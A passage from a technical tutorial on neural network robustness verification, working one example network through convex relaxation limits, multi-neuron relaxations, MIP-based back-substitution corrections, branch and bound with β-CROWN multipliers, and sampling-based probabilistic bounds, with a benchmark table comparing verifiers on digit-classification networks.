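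The objective contains only the output bounds, so an optimisation step can loosen an intermediate bound. That can make more neurons unstable and make later steps less effective. Luna prevents this by using the tightest intermediate bound found so far, but it computes the gradient as if it had used the new one. Otherwise, a slope would receive no gradient whenever an older bound replaced the one it produced, so the slope could not recover. LeCates and Wu chose not to reward tight intermediate bounds directly, because that goal can conflict with tightening the output bound, and users would have to tune the balance between the two for each network.

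### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slopes can raise the example's bound above −36.75. To see why, take the input (2, 3/2), where h₁ = 5.5 and h₂ = 0. The upper line allows a₁ to be as large as 7(5.5 + 5)/12 = 6.125. With a₂ = 0, this gives z₁ = 24.5, z₂ = 12.25 and

f = −2·24.5 + 12.25 = −36.75

The network cannot produce these values, because a₁ is really 5.5. But they satisfy every inequality in the separate relaxations of the ReLUs, so a method that uses only those inequalities cannot rule them out or lower the upper bound on z₁ below 24.5.

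Salman and colleagues call the general limit the convex relaxation barrier. It is the minimum of the linear program that Wong and Kolter started from, when the intermediate bounds also come from such programs. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* that the fast propagation methods use only some of the program's inequalities. The lower bounds from these methods therefore cannot exceed the program's minimum, whether the methods run forward or backward.

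The barrier depends on where the intermediate bounds come from. If another method supplies the true maximum of z₁, 22, the same relaxations give −33.65.

### Relaxing a ReLU together with its inputs

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues get past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The usual upper line for a₁ depends only on h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂. Their relaxation also uses the separate ranges of x₁ and x₂, which allows the bound

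a₁ ≤ (3/4)x₁ + x₂ + 5/2

The inequality holds because its right-hand side exceeds h₁ by (5/4)(2 − x₁), which is never negative on the box, and has a minimum of 0 there, at (−2, −1). At (2, 3/2) the right-hand side equals 5.5, the true value of a₁, so the inequality excludes the point that held the bound at −36.75.

With this plane and a slope of 1/2 for a₂, the bound on z₁ becomes 6x₁ + 10, which is at most 22. The final pass with slope 15/146 then gives exactly −33.

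A neuron with two inputs has at most two such planes, but one with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these planes and the two usual lower bounds together describe the tightest convex region for a single neuron whose inputs range over a box. A verifier can find the plane that a given point violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs, so it does not have to list them all.

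Their fast algorithm, FastC2V, combines a backward and a forward pass in a new way:

1. A backward pass computes the bound and the input at which the linear function attains it.
2. A forward pass starts from that single input and works out the value that the relaxation assigns to each neuron.
3. For each neuron, the algorithm looks for a plane that excludes this value and, if it finds one, replaces the upper line.
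4. Another backward pass uses the new planes, and the algorithm keeps the better of the two bounds.

A slower version, OptC2V, adds the violated planes to the linear program and solves it again. Methods such as kPoly and PRIMA instead relax several neurons of a layer jointly, which captures dependencies between them.

### Reducing the error in back-substitution

A sum of upper lines can lie above the true function everywhere, even if each line touches its own ReLU. Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with

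ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]

The two upper lines add up to x₁ + 2. Each line is exact only at the ends of its ReLU's input range, and no input puts both ReLUs at an end of their ranges. The sum is therefore too high everywhere, by at least 1, so x₁ + 1 is also a valid upper bound.

The DeepMIP method computes the smallest error at each layer of the backward pass and subtracts it from the upper bound. Finding this minimum requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, these variables indicate whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. Such programs can take exponential time to solve, but each one involves only a single layer of ReLUs, so a solver can often handle it quickly. On a small network with three inputs, the correction lowers the upper bound from 6.6 to 6. This is the tightest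 possible bound, because the network outputs 6 when the inputs are 1, −1 and 1.

DeepMIP solves one such program for every layer that a pass crosses. MiniMIP, a version that takes less computation, stops the backward pass at the first hidden layer and optimises the resulting sum of ReLUs exactly over the inputs. On the example network, this gives an upper bound of 22 on 4a₁ − 2a₂. With that bound on z₁, the final pass gives a bound of −33.

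Tjandraatmadja et al. and Zelazny et al. tested their methods on the same four networks for handwritten digits, with the same perturbations and the first 1,000 test images. The table shows how many images each method verified. The results for α-CROWN, PRIMA and MiniMIP come from Zelazny et al., and the others from Tjandraatmadja et al. The network names give the number of layers and the neurons per layer.

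| Method | 6×100 | 9×100 | 6×200 | 9×200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, intersected with IBP | 160 | 182 | 292 | 259 | 893 |
| Linear program at the barrier | 201 | 223 | 344 | 307 | 1,075 |
| α-CROWN | 207 | 223 | 349 | 308 | 1,087 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 269 | 477 | 392 | 1,417 |
| kPoly | 441 | 369 | 574 | 506 | 1,890 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 384 | 601 | 528 | 1,942 |
| PRIMA | 504 | 427 | 652 | 600 | 2,183 |
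| MiniMIP | 581 | 463 | 709 | 625 | 2,378 |
| Images with no counterexample found | 842 | 820 | 901 | 911 | 3,474 |

α-CROWN and the linear program verify almost the same number of images, which suggests that optimised slopes come very close to the barrier in practice. In theory α-CROWN cannot exceed it, so its 12 extra images probably reflect differences between the two implementations. The barrier itself is a serious limit here. Methods restricted by it verify less than a third of the images that might be robust, while MiniMIP verifies 68%.

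The stronger methods take much longer. FastC2V averaged 5 to 57 seconds per image on the seven networks that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested, about ten times as long as DeepPoly. It still verified more images than the linear program on six of them, in far less time. On the four networks in the table, OptC2V averaged 2 minutes to almost an hour. MiniMIP took 5 to 19 minutes, about 5.6 times as long as α-CROWN. Zelazny and colleagues ran their own version of α-CROWN, and their implementation used only CPUs, so a version for graphics processors could change the comparison.

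### Starting from an assumed violation

"Backward" can mean two things in neural network verification. Backward linear propagation bounds the output for every input in the region. Other backward methods assume a condition on the output and work out which inputs or hidden values are compatible with it. The forward-backward abstract interpretation of Wu and colleagues (2022), INVPROP, and Clip-and-Verify (2025) all use such conditions.

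Let the margin on the example network be f + 35. Its true minimum is 2, but the optimised bound of −36.75 leaves open whether it is always positive. The pass that produced this bound also gives a linear function:

f ≥ −(175/88)x₁ − 721/22

Any input that violated the property would have f ≤ −35. By the inequality, x₁ would then be at least 1.12, so only the part of the box with x₁ in [1.12, 2] could contain a violation.

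On this smaller box h₁ is at least 1.24, so a₁ is stable and needs no relaxation. Optimising the slopes again gives z₁ ≤ 22 and f ≥ −33. This contradicts the assumption that f ≤ −35, so the margin is positive on the whole original box.

The bound h₁ ≥ 1.24 holds only for inputs that could violate the property. At (−2, −1), for example, h₁ is −5. Such bounds narrow down where a counterexample could be, so a verifier must not reuse them as general bounds on the network. For instance, f never exceeds 11.76 on the smaller box, but it is 18.86 at (6/7, 3), which lies outside that box.

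Even without a contradiction, the calculation can help by leaving a smaller region to search or split. It also helps describe all the inputs that could lead to a given kind of output, which is useful for finding where a network might fail.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove a ReLU's relaxation by treating its positive and negative inputs as separate cases. Branch and bound repeats this, or splits the input box, until it has proved the property on every piece or found a counterexample.

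A single split at h₁ = 0 divides the example into two cases. Where h₁ ≤ 0, a₁ is 0, so f = a₂ and cannot be negative. Where h₁ ≥ 0, a₁ equals h₁, and the final pass gives a lower bound of −35.98 on f if the verifier keeps the earlier bound of 24.5 on z₁. Recomputing the bound on z₁ tightens it to 22, which raises the lower bound on f to −33.

Verifiers still need good slopes after splitting. With all slopes at 0, the lower bound on the piece with h₁ ≥ 0 is −42, the same as before the split.

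Recomputing intermediate bounds can take far more computation than the final pass, so a verifier can reuse the ones from before the split and use the time saved to process more pieces. Li and colleagues describe a pipeline that passes these bounds from the first attempt to the branch-and-bound stage. But the reused bounds may be looser than necessary, as in the example.

A split on a neuron also creates a constraint that ordinary concretisation ignores. Suppose the example is split at h₂ = 0 instead. On the piece with h₂ ≤ 0, a₂ is 0 and f = −6a₁, so the upper line for a₁ gives

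f ≥ −7x₁ − (7/2)x₂ − 35/2

Over the whole box the minimum is −42, at (2, 3). But h₂ = 6 at that point, so it lies outside this piece, which requires h₂ ≤ 0. Verifiers account for this constraint by adding βh₂ to the right-hand side, with β ≥ 0. The inequality remains valid on the piece because βh₂ is never positive there. With β = 7/8, the x₂ terms cancel and the minimum over the box rises to −36.75.

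β-CROWN includes such multipliers in the backward pass and optimises them with the slopes. According to Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, this solves a problem equivalent to the linear program with the split constraints, while keeping the speed of bound propagation. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, each piece is a linear problem and the best multipliers give its exact minimum.

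Branch and bound takes a lot of computation because the number of pieces can double with every neuron split, although a tight bound can rule out many of them early. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. Even so, verifiers normally work within a time limit and return "unknown" when it runs out.

The backward pass can also help choose where to split. When α,β-CROWN splits the input box, it can multiply the absolute value of each input's coefficient by the width of that input's range, then split the input with the largest product. For the linear bound behind −42, the product is 7 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂, so α,β-CROWN would split x₁. Li and colleagues say this rule often, but not always, works better than splitting the input with the widest range.

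### Estimating intermediate bounds by sampling

Marzari and colleagues tighten intermediate bounds by running the network on random inputs and recording each neuron's lowest and highest values. Their method, PT-LiRPA, then uses these ranges in an ordinary backward pass. The guarantee is only probabilistic, because an unsampled input may produce a value outside a neuron's recorded range.

On the example network, using 10,000 samples and slope 0 gives a lower bound of −34.4. With at least 99% confidence, this bound holds for at least 99.9% of the inputs. To cover every input, the method can widen each range by an amount estimated from the most extreme samples, which gives −34.91. This version depends on an assumption about how the neuron's values are distributed near their extremes. Both bounds are valid here, since the true minimum is −33. But estimating the output range directly from samples,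 even with the correction, gives an upper limit of 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.86.

Sampling becomes much less reliable with many inputs. For example, a neuron that adds 784 pixels with equal weights reaches its maximum only when every pixel is at its highest value, which random sampling practically never produces. In 350,000 uniform samples, the largest deviation from the centre would be only about a tenth of the largest possible deviation. Marzari and colleagues report average corrections of about 8% of the observed value with that many samples, far too little to make up the difference. IBP computes this neuron's range exactly, with very little computation.

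Their experimental results look better than this calculation suggests. For one image and a network with ten outputs, the α-CROWN intervals were 39% wider in total than the exact ones, and sampling reduced the excess to 16% while still containing every exact interval. Across seven networks, sampling with CROWN also accepted perturbations 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as those CROWN alone could certify. Part of that gain may come from ranges that are too narrow, so these results are estimates of robustness, not certified bounds.
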